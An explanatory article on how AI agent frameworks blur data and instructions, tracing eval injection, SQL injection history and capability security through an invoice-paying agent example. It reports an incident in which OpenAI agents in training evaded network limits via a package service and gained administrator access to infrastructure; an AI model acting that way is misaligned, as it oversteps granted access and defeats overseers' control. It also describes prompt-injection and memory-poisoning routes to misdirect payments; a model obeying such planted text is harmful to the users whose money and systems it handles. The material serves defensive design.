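# Where AI agent frameworks blur the boundary between data and instructions

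## How agent frameworks turn text into code and authority

An agent framework is software that runs a language model in a loop, gives it tools and context, and carries out the actions it proposes. *When Agents Do Not Stop* (2026) lists LangChain, LangGraph, the OpenAI Agents SDK, AutoGen and CrewAI as examples. A language model on its own can only return text. The framework uses some of that text to write files, search databases or make payments.

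Most software depends on keeping data separate from instructions. Data is text or values that a program should store, compare or display but never obey, such as a supplier's name, an amount or the body of an email. An instruction is text or code that determines what a program or model does next. Computers enforce this separation at several levels. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026), a position paper by researchers from Google, NVIDIA, three American universities and elsewhere, gives the example of a processor feature that prevents code from running in memory set aside for data. Agent frameworks make the separation harder to maintain because they are designed to let text determine what happens next, and much of that text comes from outsiders.

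A small company might run an agent on its accounts inbox. The agent reads suppliers' PDF invoices, looks up each supplier in a database, remembers the user's preferences (pay on Fridays, ask before spending more than 5,000 euros) and can make payments from the company's bank account. One supplier is called O'Brien, and the apostrophe in that name will cause a problem.

### One turn of the loop

*Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues, 2026) uses the programmer Simon Willison's definition of an agent as something that "runs tools in a loop to achieve a goal". The loop is short. *Understanding the Architecture of Coding Agents* (2026) prints the full loop from a research prototype, which takes 18 lines of code.

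A turn starts when something arrives, such as a user's message asking the agent to pay the latest O'Brien invoice. The framework then assembles a prompt. In Pirch and colleagues' walk-through, it fetches the session history, any relevant long-term memories and the descriptions of the available tools, combines them with the agent's standing instructions into a system prompt, and adds the user's message after it. The invoice agent's prompt would hold the developer's rules, descriptions of the tools for reading invoices and for finding and paying suppliers, the stored note about Fridays, and the user's request.

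*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the prompt in OpenAI's coding agent as a list of items, each with the role of system, developer, user or assistant, in decreasing order of priority. The role indicates how much weight the content should have, but it does not strictly separate one item from another. Before the model processes the prompt, software converts it into tokens, which are integers that stand for pieces of text, and the model receives them as one sequence. OpenAI's *Function calling* guide explains that the service inserts tool descriptions into the system message, so they become part of the same sequence.

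The model then returns either a final answer or a tool call, a structured request for the framework to run a named function with given arguments. Here the model might first request the text of the PDF, then the supplier record under the name O'Brien. The model doesn't run these functions itself. In OpenAI's five-step description of the exchange, the application runs them in the third step. The arguments arrive as JSON, a plain-text format for names and values, and the framework parses them into values its code can use.

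The framework then checks the call against a schema, a formal description of the arguments a function accepts and the type of each. Some providers enforce the schema earlier, while the model is still producing its output. Anthropic's *Strict tool use* documentation describes a setting that restricts the model to tokens the schema permits, so a booking function that expects a whole number of passengers always gets 2 rather than "two". This guarantees only the form of the arguments. A payment call with a valid account number and a positive amount still passes if the payee is wrong.

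If the call passes, the framework looks up the tool and runs it. Many frameworks check permissions before running the tool. Anthropic's *Agent loop* page describes a framework in which the developer lists tools that may run without asking and tools that may never run. The developer can also attach a hook, which is ordinary code that inspects a call and can block it. Hooks run in the application's process and outside the model's context, so text in an invoice cannot override them. Some frameworks also run tools in a sandbox, an environment with limited access to files and the network, but the sandbox may not cover every tool. Bolin notes that the Codex sandbox applies only to the shell tool that Codex supplies, and tools from other sources have to enforce their own limits.

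Last, the framework appends the result to the message list and sends the longer list back to the model. In Codex, each new prompt begins with the entire previous prompt, unchanged. Once the agent has read O'Brien's PDF, the model therefore receives the supplier's text in the same list as the developer's rules on every later pass, until the session ends or the framework compacts the list into a summary. In Anthropic's framework, the text can return even after the session ends, because resuming a saved session restores the full context, including the contents of files the agent read.

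### Four points at which text changes status

At four points in the normal operation described so far, text that entered as data can end up controlling a decision.

The most literal way to turn text into code is to evaluate it. Programming languages such as Python have a function, usually called eval, that takes a string and runs it as code. A developer who wants an agent to filter supplier records can take a shortcut by pasting the name from the tool call into a one-line expression and evaluating the result. Security engineers call this kind of operation a sink, meaning one with real effects that a value can reach, such as running code, opening a file or querying a database. NVIDIA's AI red team, which tests the security of AI systems before they go into production, counts the use of eval and similar functions on model output without enough isolation among the most serious problems it keeps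 finding. It says developers may use these functions to draw plots and sometimes extend them to tasks such as arithmetic. Coding agents run model-written programs on purpose and rely mainly on isolation for safety, but the supplier lookup was never meant to run a program from the model.

Text can also gain power without becoming code, when it is used as a tool argument. The argument selects the file, recipient or account, and the tool then acts with whatever authority it holds, meaning its permission to do things such as write a file or send money. A payment tool, for example, holds the company's banking credentials. When the model fills in an account number, the tool sends the money on the company's authority, regardless of who first wrote that number down. A program in this position is classically called a confused deputy, because someone who lacks its authority leads it to use that authority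 for them. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* points out that adversarial data can poison tool arguments even when the agent ignores every instruction in that data. For example, an invoice can simply list the wrong bank details.

To reduce the model's work, OpenAI's guide advises that when the application already knows which order a refund concerns, code should supply the order number and the refund function should not take it as an argument. The same approach could also keep the account number printed on the PDF from reaching the bank. The invoice agent's model would name a supplier, and code would fetch that supplier's account number from the database.

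Developers most easily overlook saved state, because the framework wrote it and so it looks like the framework's own. Some frameworks save program objects as text or bytes and later rebuild them, which is called deserialisation. If a saved record can specify which objects to build, anyone who influenced the record can also influence what the program does. Other state is plain prose. Pirch and colleagues warn that when an agent compacts its memory, tool errors or maliciously injected data may persist and influence later behaviour. For example, if an agent summarises a week's work, a sentence from a PDF might survive as the note "O'Brien payments go to the new account". The next week, the framework loads that note beside the real preference about Fridays, and nothing in the prompt records that one came from the user and the other from a supplier. Instruction files increase the risk further.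 Anthropic advises developers to keep persistent rules in a file whose content the framework re-injects on every request, so anything else that gets into the file is re-injected too.

The fourth point is the document itself, which can steer the model just by being in the prompt. The model's next output depends on the document, even though no interpreter runs it and it fills no argument directly. Prompt injection is text in a model's input that makes the model depart from the task its developer or user set. It is indirect when the text arrives in a document, a web page or a tool result. Pirch and colleagues examined four widely used open-source agents and found that all four put trusted and untrusted text into one shared context.

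Much of the text in an invoice should affect what an agent does, including the due date, the amount and any request to quote a reference number. The model therefore can't simply disregard everything in a document that resembles an instruction. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* raises the same difficulty with agents that learn to use a service by reading its documentation. They have to act on directions in retrieved text, and a rule against doing so would make them much less useful.

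### Two failures under one name

Two kinds of failure occur at these points, with different causes and different fixes, though people often call both prompt injection. The supplier O'Brien is an example of the first kind, and it involves no attacker.

Suppose the lookup tool builds its filter by putting the supplier's name in single quotation marks, as in `name == 'O'Brien'`. Python treats the apostrophe as the closing quotation mark, tries to read the rest of the name as code, and reports an error, so O'Brien goes unpaid. The model extracted the right name and passed it to the right function in a form that any schema would accept. The error arose in the tool's ordinary code, which treated a string as code. MITRE's *CWE-95*, an entry in a public catalogue of software weaknesses, calls this eval injection, in which a program evaluates input without first neutralising any code syntax in it.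 The syntax in O'Brien's name is accidental, but an attacker would choose it deliberately.

The flaw is decades older than language models and can be fixed entirely in software. The tool can compare the name with each record as a value, without building an expression. The database equivalent is a parameterised query, whose structure the programmer sets before any values arrive. MITRE's first recommendation is to rewrite the code so that it does not need eval. Despite the flaw's age, the April 2026 version of the entry rates it "Often Prevalent" in AI and machine-learning technology.

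Even after a programmer fixes the lookup, an invoice can contain a passage telling the software that processes it where to send the money. If the model treats the passage as an order, it returns a payment call with the sender's account number. Every value in the call has the correct type, and no string runs as code. MITRE's *CWE-1427* describes the underlying weakness as building prompts in a way that leaves the model unable to distinguish outside input from the developer's directives. The fix for the lookup doesn't help, because the attack doesn't rely on a quotation mark or other special character. The passage is ordinary prose, and the model processes it in the same way as the rest of the prompt.

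Either failure can happen alone, but they do the most harm when the second feeds the first. For example, a passage in an invoice leads the model to put code where the supplier's name should be. The schema accepts the code because it is a string, and the unrepaired lookup evaluates it. This is remote code execution, in which someone with no access to a machine gets it to run code of their choosing. Here the attacker only had to email the company a PDF. Microsoft's security researchers demonstrated this kind of chain in the company's own Semantic Kernel framework, where a default search filter evaluated a value that came from the model.

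Microsoft concludes that the model "itself isn't the issue" and that the vulnerability lies in how frameworks and tools trust the parsed data. This is right for code execution. Once the filter stops evaluating strings, no invoice can reach the interpreter through it, even if its text misleads the model. But the conclusion understates the model's role in other failures. The misdirected payment involved no faulty filter, and the tool worked as its developer intended. The payment went wrong because a supplier's text determined the payee, and a payment tool that accepts any account number cannot detect this.

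Public vulnerability records do not always separate prompt injection from conventional injection flaws. MITRE's *CWE-1426*, an entry on unvalidated model output, calls prompt injection "an attack that works against many different weaknesses". It adds that many vulnerabilities reported as prompt injection appear to be typical injection flaws in which the hostile input comes from a model rather than directly from the attacker. It compares these to second-order SQL injection, where hostile text stored in a database takes effect only when a later query uses it. Under the entry's guidance, analysts should record a case as code injection when model output goes straight into a component that executes code. Yet in April 2025 the entry still assigned most other prompt injection cases to the older category of command injection, months after the catalogue had gained a separate entry for prompt injection.

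OWASP, a non-profit that publishes widely used lists of security risks, separates prompt injection from unsafe handling of model output. Its 2025 list for language-model applications ranks prompt injection first and *LLM05:2025 Improper Output Handling* fifth. The latter covers software that passes model output unchecked into shells, eval, database queries or file paths.

A single flaw can be both operating-system command injection and prompt injection. A record that CIRCL, Luxembourg's computer incident response centre, carried in November 2026 gives both labels to a flaw in Kiro Web, a hosted development service from Amazon. Crafted content could lead to commands running in a customer's environment when the agent repeated the content back to the user. Amazon has fixed the flaw. The record ties it to agents running particular models, which suggests that the same faulty software could be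 dangerous with one model and apparently safe with another. A developer who tested only with the second model would have seen nothing wrong, and a later change of model could have made the flaw exploitable without any change to the code.

Microsoft recommends that tool developers treat any parameter the model can influence as attacker-controlled input, which is the safest working assumption. In the invoice agent, this covers the supplier's name, the amount, the account number and the saved notes, since the model wrote those too. The lookup should handle O'Brien's name only as a value. Before any money moves, the payment tool should compare the account number with the one on file, a check that works the same way whatever the invoice led the model to propose.

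## What the history of SQL injection shows

The apostrophe in O'Brien's name, which broke a Python expression in the invoice agent's lookup, can break a database query in the same way. Most business databases use SQL, a language for finding and changing records. SQL injection happens when a value from outside becomes part of an SQL command. The first public description dates from 1998. Programmers have since tried several remedies, roughly one after another, so the history of SQL injection works as a crude natural experiment in separating data from instructions.

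### How an apostrophe changes a query

Suppose the supplier lookup queries a SQL database. The programmer writes the start and end of the query, and the program inserts the supplier's name between them by concatenation (joining pieces of text). For a supplier named Murphy, the query is `SELECT account FROM suppliers WHERE name = 'Murphy'`.

The database receives this as one string of characters. Its parser, which works out the grammar of a query, treats everything between the two quotation marks as text. It then builds a tree with the SELECT statement at the top, the condition on a branch below and the text Murphy at the end of that branch. For the other supplier, the query ends in `name = 'O'Brien'`. As Python did, the parser ends the text after the O. It then reads Brien as SQL instead of as part of the name, and fails. An attacker would choose the characters after the apostrophe so that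 the query still parses but does something the programmer never intended.

SQL injection works because the program joins the programmer's code and the invoice text into one string before the database parses it. Nothing in that string marks which characters came from the programmer and which from the invoice.

A parameterised query reverses that order. The programmer writes `SELECT account FROM suppliers WHERE name = ?`, with the question mark as a placeholder. The database parses this text without the supplier's name, producing a tree that compares `name` with an empty slot. The program sends the supplier's name separately, and the database compares it with the name in each record. The parser never reads the supplied name, so an apostrophe in it cannot close a quotation. The tree keeps the same shape whether the value is Murphy, O'Brien or hostile SQL, which would match no supplier.

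### Injection as a change in the parse tree

*The Essence of Command Injection Attacks in Web Applications* (Su and Wassermann, 2006) gives the first formal definition of the attack. It models an application as a function P that takes inputs i₁ to iₙ, passes each through a filter f, and joins the results with constant strings to produce a query q. The query is an injection attack if it meets two conditions:

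- q has a valid parse tree.
- For at least one input iₖ, the filtered text fₖ(iₖ) appears in q but is not a valid syntactic form there.

A piece of text is a valid syntactic form if a single node of the query's parse tree covers exactly that text and is of a type the programmer permits, such as a string or a number. The name Murphy qualifies because one node covers it exactly. An input that closes the quotation and adds a condition fails because its characters are spread over several branches. O'Brien's query has no parse tree, so it counts as an error rather than an attack, even though the same line of code would let an attack through.

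The definition is a rule about how much of the tree an input may occupy, so it needs no list of dangerous characters or words to identify hostile text. It treats the constant parts of the query as what the programmer meant, so if the programmer mistakenly writes a query that deletes a needed table, that is not injection.

Su and Wassermann implemented the definition in a tool called SQLCHECK. It puts markers around each input and carries them through the program, then parses the finished query with a grammar that allows markers only around permitted forms. They tested it on five web applications, each in two programming languages. It blocked all 36,848 attack requests and allowed all 7,648 legitimate ones, taking about three milliseconds per query. The attacks came from an independent research group's collection of real-world cases, and nobody had designed them to defeat SQLCHECK. Su and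 Wassermann acknowledge that an attacker might guess the markers, and propose that the tool neutralise any copies of them it finds in the input.

### Escaping and filtering

Early remedies still concatenated the value into the query but tried to make it harmless first. One was escaping, which rewrites characters that have a special meaning in SQL. The program doubles the apostrophe in `O'Brien` to give `O''Brien`, which the database treats as a single apostrophe inside the text, so the lookup works.

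However, the right treatment depends on where the value goes in the query. Su and Wassermann describe a shop's web page that escapes quotation marks in both values it receives, a customer's name and a card type. The card type is a number, and numbers in SQL have no quotation marks around them. An attacker can therefore add a condition there without using a quotation mark, and the page can reveal every stored card number even though the programmer escaped both inputs.

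Filters reject suspicious input instead of rewriting it. They may look for known attack strings, limit the length of a value or match it against a pattern. A filter that bans apostrophes rejects the name O'Brien and still leaves numeric fields open to injection. A blocklist also has to anticipate every form an attack can take. Su and Wassermann object more broadly that none of these filters can establish anything about the structure of the resulting query.

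The US government eventually took the same position. In their March 2024 alert, *Malicious Cyber Actors Use SQL Injection Vulnerabilities to Compromise Systems*, the cybersecurity agency CISA and the FBI call this kind of input cleaning brittle, hard to enforce at scale and often possible to bypass. They recommend parameterised queries instead.

### Why a known repair spread slowly

That fix was already old. The alert notes that in 2004 the widely used database MySQL introduced prepared statements, the usual mechanism for parameterised queries. By 2007 some specialists were calling SQL injection an "unforgivable" vulnerability.

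Many programmers kept concatenating SQL statements long after a better method was available. In *Measuring the Absolute and Relative Prevalence of SQL Concatenations and SQL-Identifier Injections*, Momeni, Laverghetta and colleagues analysed 4.76 million source files from 944,316 GitHub projects. They found at least one concatenated SQL statement in 42% of the Java files, 56% of the C# files and 91% of the PHP files. These figures don't measure vulnerability, since a program may safely join strings that its own programmer wrote, and GitHub also holds coursework and abandoned experiments. Copying from tutorials is one likely reason the habit persisted. An earlier study that Momeni and colleagues cite compared public tutorials with code on GitHub and found 117 vulnerabilities across 64,415 PHP files.

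In the Google technical report *Safe Coding*, Kern (2025) blames development tools that make it too easy to introduce SQL injection. One example is a helper function that accepts a fragment of SQL and pastes it into a query. Everyone who calls the helper becomes responsible for the safety of that fragment, including programmers who have never looked inside the function. In a large program, a single unsafe call can create a vulnerability even if the rest of the code is written carefully.

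### Making the unsafe query hard to write

Library developers responded by making the safe method the usual one. With an object-relational mapper, a programmer requests records through function calls and the library writes the SQL. jOOQ, a Java library, runs every statement as a prepared statement by default. CISA and the FBI want software manufacturers to provide such libraries and to check every proposed code change for unsafe queries.

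A default is only as safe as the library that implements it. One vulnerability report that Momeni and colleagues reviewed concerned a mapper that one of them had used extensively and believed secure. Function names can also mislead. In WordPress, the website software, the `prepare` function escapes the values and returns a finished string for another function to run, instead of creating a prepared statement.

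Google went further and took the choice away from most of its programmers. An ordinary string doesn't record how a program built it, so a database function can't check whether someone has pasted outside text into a query. Kern describes how Google's query function instead accepts only a separate type, TrustedSqlString. Only a small set of approved functions can create values of this type, and they accept only strings that appear literally in the program's source code.

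O'Brien's name arrives while the program is running, so it cannot be in the source code. If a programmer appends it to the query, the program doesn't compile, so the name can only go in as a parameter. Another automatic check blocks direct calls to the old string-based function, and a team of specialists reviews the few modules that need an exception.

Kern reports no known SQL injection vulnerability in more than a decade across the hundreds of Google applications that use these interfaces. The guarantee is incomplete, because some languages let code bypass a type's protections, and a determined programmer could still turn untrusted text into a trusted string. Kern accepts this because the design is meant to stop well-intentioned developers from making mistakes, not to contain malicious ones. The assumption that developers mean well is weaker when a coding agent writes the program, because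 a document the agent has read may have influenced the code.

Google applied the same approach to cross-site scripting, the equivalent fault in web pages. If a page includes a supplier's name without precautions, the browser may parse part of the name as a script and run it for anyone viewing the page. The standard fix is output encoding, which converts characters with a special meaning in HTML into forms that the browser only displays. Wang, Bangert and Kern write in *If It's Not Secure, It Should Not Compile* that decades of experience had shown that inspection and testing alone do not eliminate the fault from complex applications.

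Trusted Types moves part of the enforcement into the browser. Once a site turns it on, the browser functions that can convert text into active page content refuse ordinary strings and accept only values that have passed through a policy the developer has defined. In *Eliminating XSS by adopting Trusted Types*, Guðmundsson (2021) reports that an analysis of Google's bug-bounty reports found that Trusted Types would prevent at least 61% of the cases in which a page's own script inserts the hostile text. Google's frameworks combine Trusted Types with templates that encode output automatically, and Kern reports that hundreds of complex applications built on these frameworks now average less than one cross-site scripting report a year in total.

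In *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents*, Narisetty, Kore and colleagues (2026) group both faults with the buffer overflow, in which input overruns the memory set aside for it and overwrites values that control the program. They list non-executable memory, a processor feature that keeps stored data from running as code, among the repairs, and conclude that for this family of faults "detection lost and structure won". Non-executable memory was only a partial fix, because it doesn't prevent the overrun itself. Memory-safety flaws still made up 76% of vulnerabilities in Google's Android system in 2019. Kern reports that the share fell to 24% by 2024, after the Android team began to favour programming languages that rule out such errors.

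### How common SQL injection is now

Accounts of how common SQL injection is today seem to contradict each other. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a post for Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, David C argues that prompt injection differs in kind from SQL injection. He says SQL injection peaked around 2010 and is now rare in websites thanks to better defaults and approaches, but he gives no figures.

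Public vulnerability catalogues suggest the opposite. Momeni and colleagues counted 3,757 reports of SQL injection published in 2022 and 2023. MITRE's *2025 CWE Top 25 Most Dangerous Software Weaknesses* (2025) ranks SQL injection second, up from third a year earlier. MITRE's *2025 CWE Top 25 Key Insights* (2025) reports that the number of records assigned to it rose by almost 1,000 in a year.

The flaw can still do enormous damage. In 2023 a criminal group called Cl0p exploited it in file-transfer software from the company Progress. The attacks affected 2,769 organisations and almost 95 million people, according to figures from the security firm Emsisoft reported in Security Boulevard's *CISA, FBI Push Software Developers to Eliminate SQL Injection Flaws* (2024). The campaign prompted the CISA and FBI alert.

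*The Ten Most Critical Web Application Security Risks* (2025), OWASP's latest ranking for web applications, draws on tests of more than 2.8 million applications and is separate from OWASP's list for language models. Injection drops from third place to fifth in this edition. This is weak evidence of a decline, because the category covers 38 kinds of weakness, including cross-site scripting, and it kept its position relative to two neighbouring categories while others overtook all three. OWASP's description of SQL injection as low in frequency and high in impact is more useful.

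Much of the disagreement comes from counting different things. OWASP measures the share of tested applications that contain a weakness at least once. The catalogues count reported flaws in products, so a flaw in an obscure plug-in adds as much to the total as one in a program that runs on a million sites. MITRE also warns that its numbers rose partly because the catalogue grew and because the organisations that publish records changed how they classify them. SQL injection could therefore have become rare in the typical website while the number of reports kept rising. None of these sources has measured it the same way from 1998 to the present.

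The history of SQL injection supports only limited causal claims about the industry as a whole, because frameworks, scanners, bug bounties and hosted services all changed over the same years, and no comparable group of programmers went without them. The history is evidence against the idea that a good fix is enough once it exists, since MySQL's programmers had one in 2004 and SQL injection continued.

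Google's record is better evidence, because its applications had no reported cases for a decade in which the flaw remained common elsewhere. But Google has unusually strong security staff, Kern gives no count of SQL injection from before the change, and some flaws may have gone unreported. A bound value cannot alter the query because the database parses the query before it uses the value, and this is true regardless of the statistics. The statistics don't show how much of the improvement came from parameterised queries and how much came from forcing programmers to use them.

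### What parameters cannot protect

A placeholder can stand for a value but not for every part of a query. If the invoice agent's user wants suppliers sorted by name one day and by amount owed the next, the program has to change a column name, which SQL treats as part of the query's structure. Momeni and colleagues examined ten database interfaces in four programming languages and found none that could bind the name of a table or column. Programmers who need to vary a name therefore fall back on concatenation. Among the files that concatenated SQL, 27% of the Java, 22% of the C# and 6% of the PHP files concatenated table or column names. The researchers tested a subset of the applications and judged about 23% exploitable in practice. At least 300 of the 3,757 vulnerability reports they read, or 8%, involved this limitation.

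An allowlist can close this gap. The program holds the permitted column names in its source code and uses the request only to choose among them. If the model's output names a column that is not on the list, the program refuses the request. This also fits Google's rule, since a programmer wrote every string that reaches the query.

A safely stored value can still cause problems when a later query uses it. Suppose the program saves O'Brien's name with a parameterised query, and the database stores it correctly, apostrophe included. Months later, a reporting job reads the name back and concatenates it into a new query, which the apostrophe breaks. If the name were hostile, this would be second-order SQL injection. A parameter protects only the query that uses it, so each later query needs its own. A programmer can easily miss this, because a value from the company's own database looks trustworthy.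 LangGraph's code for saving agents' state has also had SQL injection vulnerabilities.

Using a parameter also doesn't ensure that its value is the right one. If an invoice leads the model to look up the wrong supplier, the query keeps its intended structure, so no injection has taken place by Su and Wassermann's definition.

Parameters protect least when the query has no fixed structure. Some agents write whole SQL queries to answer a user's question, so the model supplies the structure as well as the values. Su and Wassermann dealt with a milder version of this problem in Bugzilla, a bug-tracking system that lets users save search conditions for later. They let an input fill a larger part of the query's parse tree, such as a complete condition, but no more. An attacker could then change which records a search returned but could not alter the database. An agent that writes entire queries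 would need a similar limit on the statements it may produce, or a database account that can only read the records its task requires.

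## What capability security says about authority

Parameterised queries don't prevent the misdirected payment, because no string runs as code in it. The question is whose permission the payment used. Operating-system researchers took up this kind of question in the 1960s, when many people's programs began to share one machine, and capability security was one of their answers.

### The compiler and the billing file

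The standard example comes from Norm Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* (1988), which describes it as a nearly true story. About eleven years earlier, the company Tymshare sold time on shared computers. It kept a compiler, a program that translates source code into a form the machine can run, in a directory named SYSX. The compiler recorded statistics about its use in a file called STAT, also in SYSX, and wrote optional debugging output to any file the user named. Tymshare gave the compiler a licence to write to files in SYSX so that it could update STAT.

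SYSX also held BILL, the file of billing records. A user learned its name and gave it to the compiler as the destination for debugging output. When the compiler tried to open BILL, the operating system allowed it because the compiler had the licence, and the output overwrote the billing records.

The compiler had no reason of its own to write to BILL, but it used its permission to do so because a user with no right to the file had supplied the name. Hardy considers the obvious checks and rejects them all. The compiler can't refuse to write to other directories, because users have good reasons to send output there. It can't refuse everything in SYSX, because someone with legitimate access might want output there. A ban on BILL would leave other sensitive files exposed, and programmers would have to update it whenever a new one appeared. The output code was correct when its programmer wrote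 it, and became wrong only when Tymshare added the licence.

Tymshare then added a system call that let the compiler specify whether it was using its own authority or the user's. A request to open BILL on the user's authority would correctly fail. But some applications needed more than two authorities, and programs also held authority over things other than files. The last time Hardy wrote out the conditions for opening a file, they contained fourteen ANDs and ORs.

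*Proof-of-Continuity* (2026) formally defines a confused deputy, using a pair (o, r) to represent a right r over an object o. The problem occurs when a user who lacks (o, r) sends a request to a deputy that has it, and the deputy exercises (o, r) as a result. Read literally, this also covers the compiler's normal work. A user with no right to STAT runs the compiler, and the compiler writes to STAT, as Tymshare intended. Many privileged programs exist to do things that their users can't do alone, so a mismatch in permissions does not by itself indicate a fault. Miller, Yee and Shapiro's *Capability Myths Demolished* (2003) better describes the problem as the compiler using its legitimate authority for the wrong purpose.

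### Joining the name to the permission

A capability is an unforgeable reference that names a resource and carries the right to use it. Saltzer and Schroeder, in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975), compare it to a ticket that proves its holder's right of access. They credit the capability system to Jack Dennis and Earl Van Horn, whose 1966 design gives each computation a list of capabilities. A program uses a capability by giving the capability's position in the list. Position 3 might hold a capability for a file that the program may read but not change, and an empty position refers to nothing.

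Under Hardy's solution, the compiler holds a capability for STAT and uses it only for statistics. A user who wants debugging output passes the compiler a capability for the file that should receive it. A user with no right to BILL has no capability for it, and so cannot pass one. The user can still type "(SYSX)BILL", but the text no longer opens anything. The compiler needs no list of forbidden names, and nobody has to foresee that a billing file will later be stored beside a statistics file.

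Many operating systems instead use access control lists, which record beside each resource who may use it. Both methods can be shown in a table with users down the side, files across the top and permissions in the cells, where an access list is a column and a capability list is a row. Miller and colleagues object that this table makes the methods look equivalent because it leaves out how a program refers to a file. With access lists, the program gets the file's name, perhaps from a stranger, and the system looks up the permission separately. With capabilities, the program's reference to the file is also its permission, so nobody can supply one without the other.

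Miller and colleagues call authority ambient when a program exercises it without selecting it. When a Unix program opens a file, it gives the file's name but no credentials, and the request succeeds if the account running the program has permission. *From Attack Surface to Defense Architecture* (2026) finds the same arrangement in coding agents, where shell commands, inherited credentials and network connections all run under a single ambient identity.

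Making a program choose its credentials helps but isn't enough. Miller and colleagues compare credentials to keys, and point out that a program that tries every key until one fits can still become a confused deputy. Hardy's compiler would still have opened BILL that way. A capability avoids this because the reference that identifies the file is itself the key.

The word "capability" also has looser uses. Unix-like systems have "POSIX capabilities", one of which lets a program change the owner of any file on the machine. CaMeL, a research design for agents, uses the word for labels attached to values.

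### Keeping text from becoming a permission

Capability security depends on programs being unable to forge capabilities. Saltzer and Schroeder describe hardware that adds one extra bit to every memory location. The bit is on if the location holds a capability and off if it holds ordinary data. The processor accepts a capability only from a location whose bit is on, and any ordinary write turns the bit off. A program that copies a capability's bit pattern into memory this way therefore produces only data.

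CHERI, a processor design from the University of Cambridge and SRI International, applies this idea to pointers, the memory addresses programs use to find data. A CHERI pointer includes the limits of the memory it may reach and the operations it permits, and a hidden tag marks it as valid. If a program writes ordinary data over any part of the pointer, the processor clears the tag and no longer accepts the pointer as valid. A program can derive new pointers from old ones, but never with wider limits or more permissions. An attacker who gets text into memory therefore can't turn that text into a working pointer. CHERI can protect the software around a model, but it can't separate a supplier's words from the developer's in a prompt, because the tags apply to pointers and not to the meaning of text.

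In *Protection in Programming Languages*, Morris (1973) achieved a similar separation in software. His Createseal function returns a matched pair of functions, Seal and Unseal. Seal wraps a value so that other code can pass it around but not inspect or alter it. Only the matching Unseal can recover the value, and it reports an error if given anything its Seal did not produce.

Morris's example is a small library for numerical intervals, which it stores as pairs of numbers with the smaller one first. Without seals, any pair of numbers could pass for an interval, which Morris calls impersonation. With seals, the programmer can prove by induction that a property p holds for every interval. The programmer assumes that p holds for whatever Unseal returns, then shows that p holds for every value the library passes to Seal. If Seal is private to the library, the programmer has to examine only the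 library's code.

A variant that Morris calls a trademark leaves the value readable but certifies which code produced it. Google's TrustedSqlString, which only approved functions can create, works much like a trademark. The invoice agent could use a trademark for payees. Only the company's supplier register could create a value of type PayeeAccount, and the payment tool would reject anything else. Digits copied from a PDF would fail even if they matched the account on file, because they would still be an ordinary string.

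Some systems represent a capability as a secret string of bits. Miller and colleagues note that such systems can fail to separate passing data from passing authority, unless their designers add protection. An access token in an agent's prompt has the same weakness, since the model could repeat it in an email. A language model outputs only text, so it can't hold an unforgeable reference. The framework can hold the capabilities and let the model refer to each one by its position in a list, as programs did in Dennis and Van Horn's design.

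### How much authority to grant, and where to check it

Capabilities determine how a program receives authority, but a designer still has to decide how much to grant. Under Saltzer and Schroeder's principle of least privilege, every program and user should work with the fewest privileges the job requires, which limits the damage from mistakes as well as attacks. Their principle of complete mediation requires the system to check every access to every object, including during start-up, recovery and maintenance. It also calls for designers to be suspicious of any shortcut that reuses the result of an earlier check, because permissions may have changed since. Saltzer and Schroeder presented their principles as warnings rather than absolute rules.

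Pirch and colleagues apply these ideas to agents by treating the model as an untrusted user, the framework as the core of an operating system, and tools as the controlled functions through which the model reaches resources. All four agents they examined enforced file permissions at the same privilege level as the code that processed input. An attacker who gained control of that code could therefore also interfere with the permission check.

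A check also fails if there is a way around it. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* analyses an incident in which OpenAI's agents, during internal training and evaluation with some safeguards disabled, got past restrictions on their network access. The agents could not connect to the internet directly, but a shared service for fetching software packages could make outside requests for them. They then compromised infrastructure at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and gained administrator access to an OpenAI research cluster. No outside attacker directed them. The paper treats this as a failure of complete mediation and least privilege, among other principles. The package service was also a confused deputy in Hardy's sense, because it used its own internet access on behalf of agents that were not supposed to have any.

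### The payment tool as a deputy

Hardy writes that the compiler "serves two masters". *From Attack Surface to Defense Architecture* identifies a coding agent's two masters as the person who installed it and whatever outside file or tool description it last retrieved. The invoice agent's masters are the company and the supplier's PDF.

*A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security* (2026) defines a confused deputy as an agent that reaches a resource its authenticated user may not access. In its example, an employee asks for everyone's salary, and the agent has access to the personnel database although the employee does not. That definition does not cover the misdirected payment, because the bookkeeper who gave the agent its task is entitled to pay suppliers. Whoever wrote the PDF lacked that authority, but never logged in.

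In the misdirected payment, the account number corresponds to the file name BILL, and the company's banking credentials correspond to the compiler's licence. Anyone can print an account number on an invoice, just as anyone could type a file name. The number identifies an account, but the right to spend the company's money comes from the tool.

In a capability design, the company's software would create a payment capability when the bookkeeper approves a supplier, tied to that supplier's account on file. When the bookkeeper asks the agent to pay O'Brien, the framework would put O'Brien's capability on the agent's list, and the model would issue a call to pay item 1. The call has no field for an account number, so the model can't enter the one on the PDF.

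A tool that compares every account number with the supplier register would block the same fraud, but the designs differ when a programmer makes a mistake. If someone forgets the comparison, the tool can pay any account, whereas if someone forgets to grant the capability, O'Brien goes unpaid and complains. Saltzer and Schroeder preferred systems that start with no access and add permissions, because errors in such systems tend to cause refusals, which people notice quickly.

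### Misusing a valid capability

Suppose that, to save effort, the framework gives the agent capabilities for all of the company's suppliers. A passage in one invoice could lead the model to pay the wrong supplier, or to pay O'Brien twice. Every capability in those calls would be genuine. Miller and colleagues acknowledge that a deputy avoids confusion only if it keeps track of the purpose of each authority it holds. In Hardy's compiler, a programmer can tie each capability to its purpose in code, because the line that writes statistics always uses the capability for STAT. In the agent, the model chooses a capability from the list after reading the PDF. This is one reason David C of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre calls a language model an "inherently confusable deputy".

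Even a short list does not prevent every leak. *DelegateGuard* (2026) proves that a monitor cannot prevent leaks to a destination that is both authorised and visible to outsiders if it checks whether each action is authorised but not what or how much the agent sends. For example, an agent that may email O'Brien a payment notice can include another supplier's prices. The payment itself might also leak information, since O'Brien can see its amount and any reference text. *DelegateGuard* concludes that designers must combine capabilities with content monitoring and explicit rules for releasing information.

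In some tasks, the target also has to come from a document. A new supplier has no account on file, and the invoice may be the company's only source for the account number. A capability system can only require someone with the right authority to create the capability; it can't determine whether the number is genuine.

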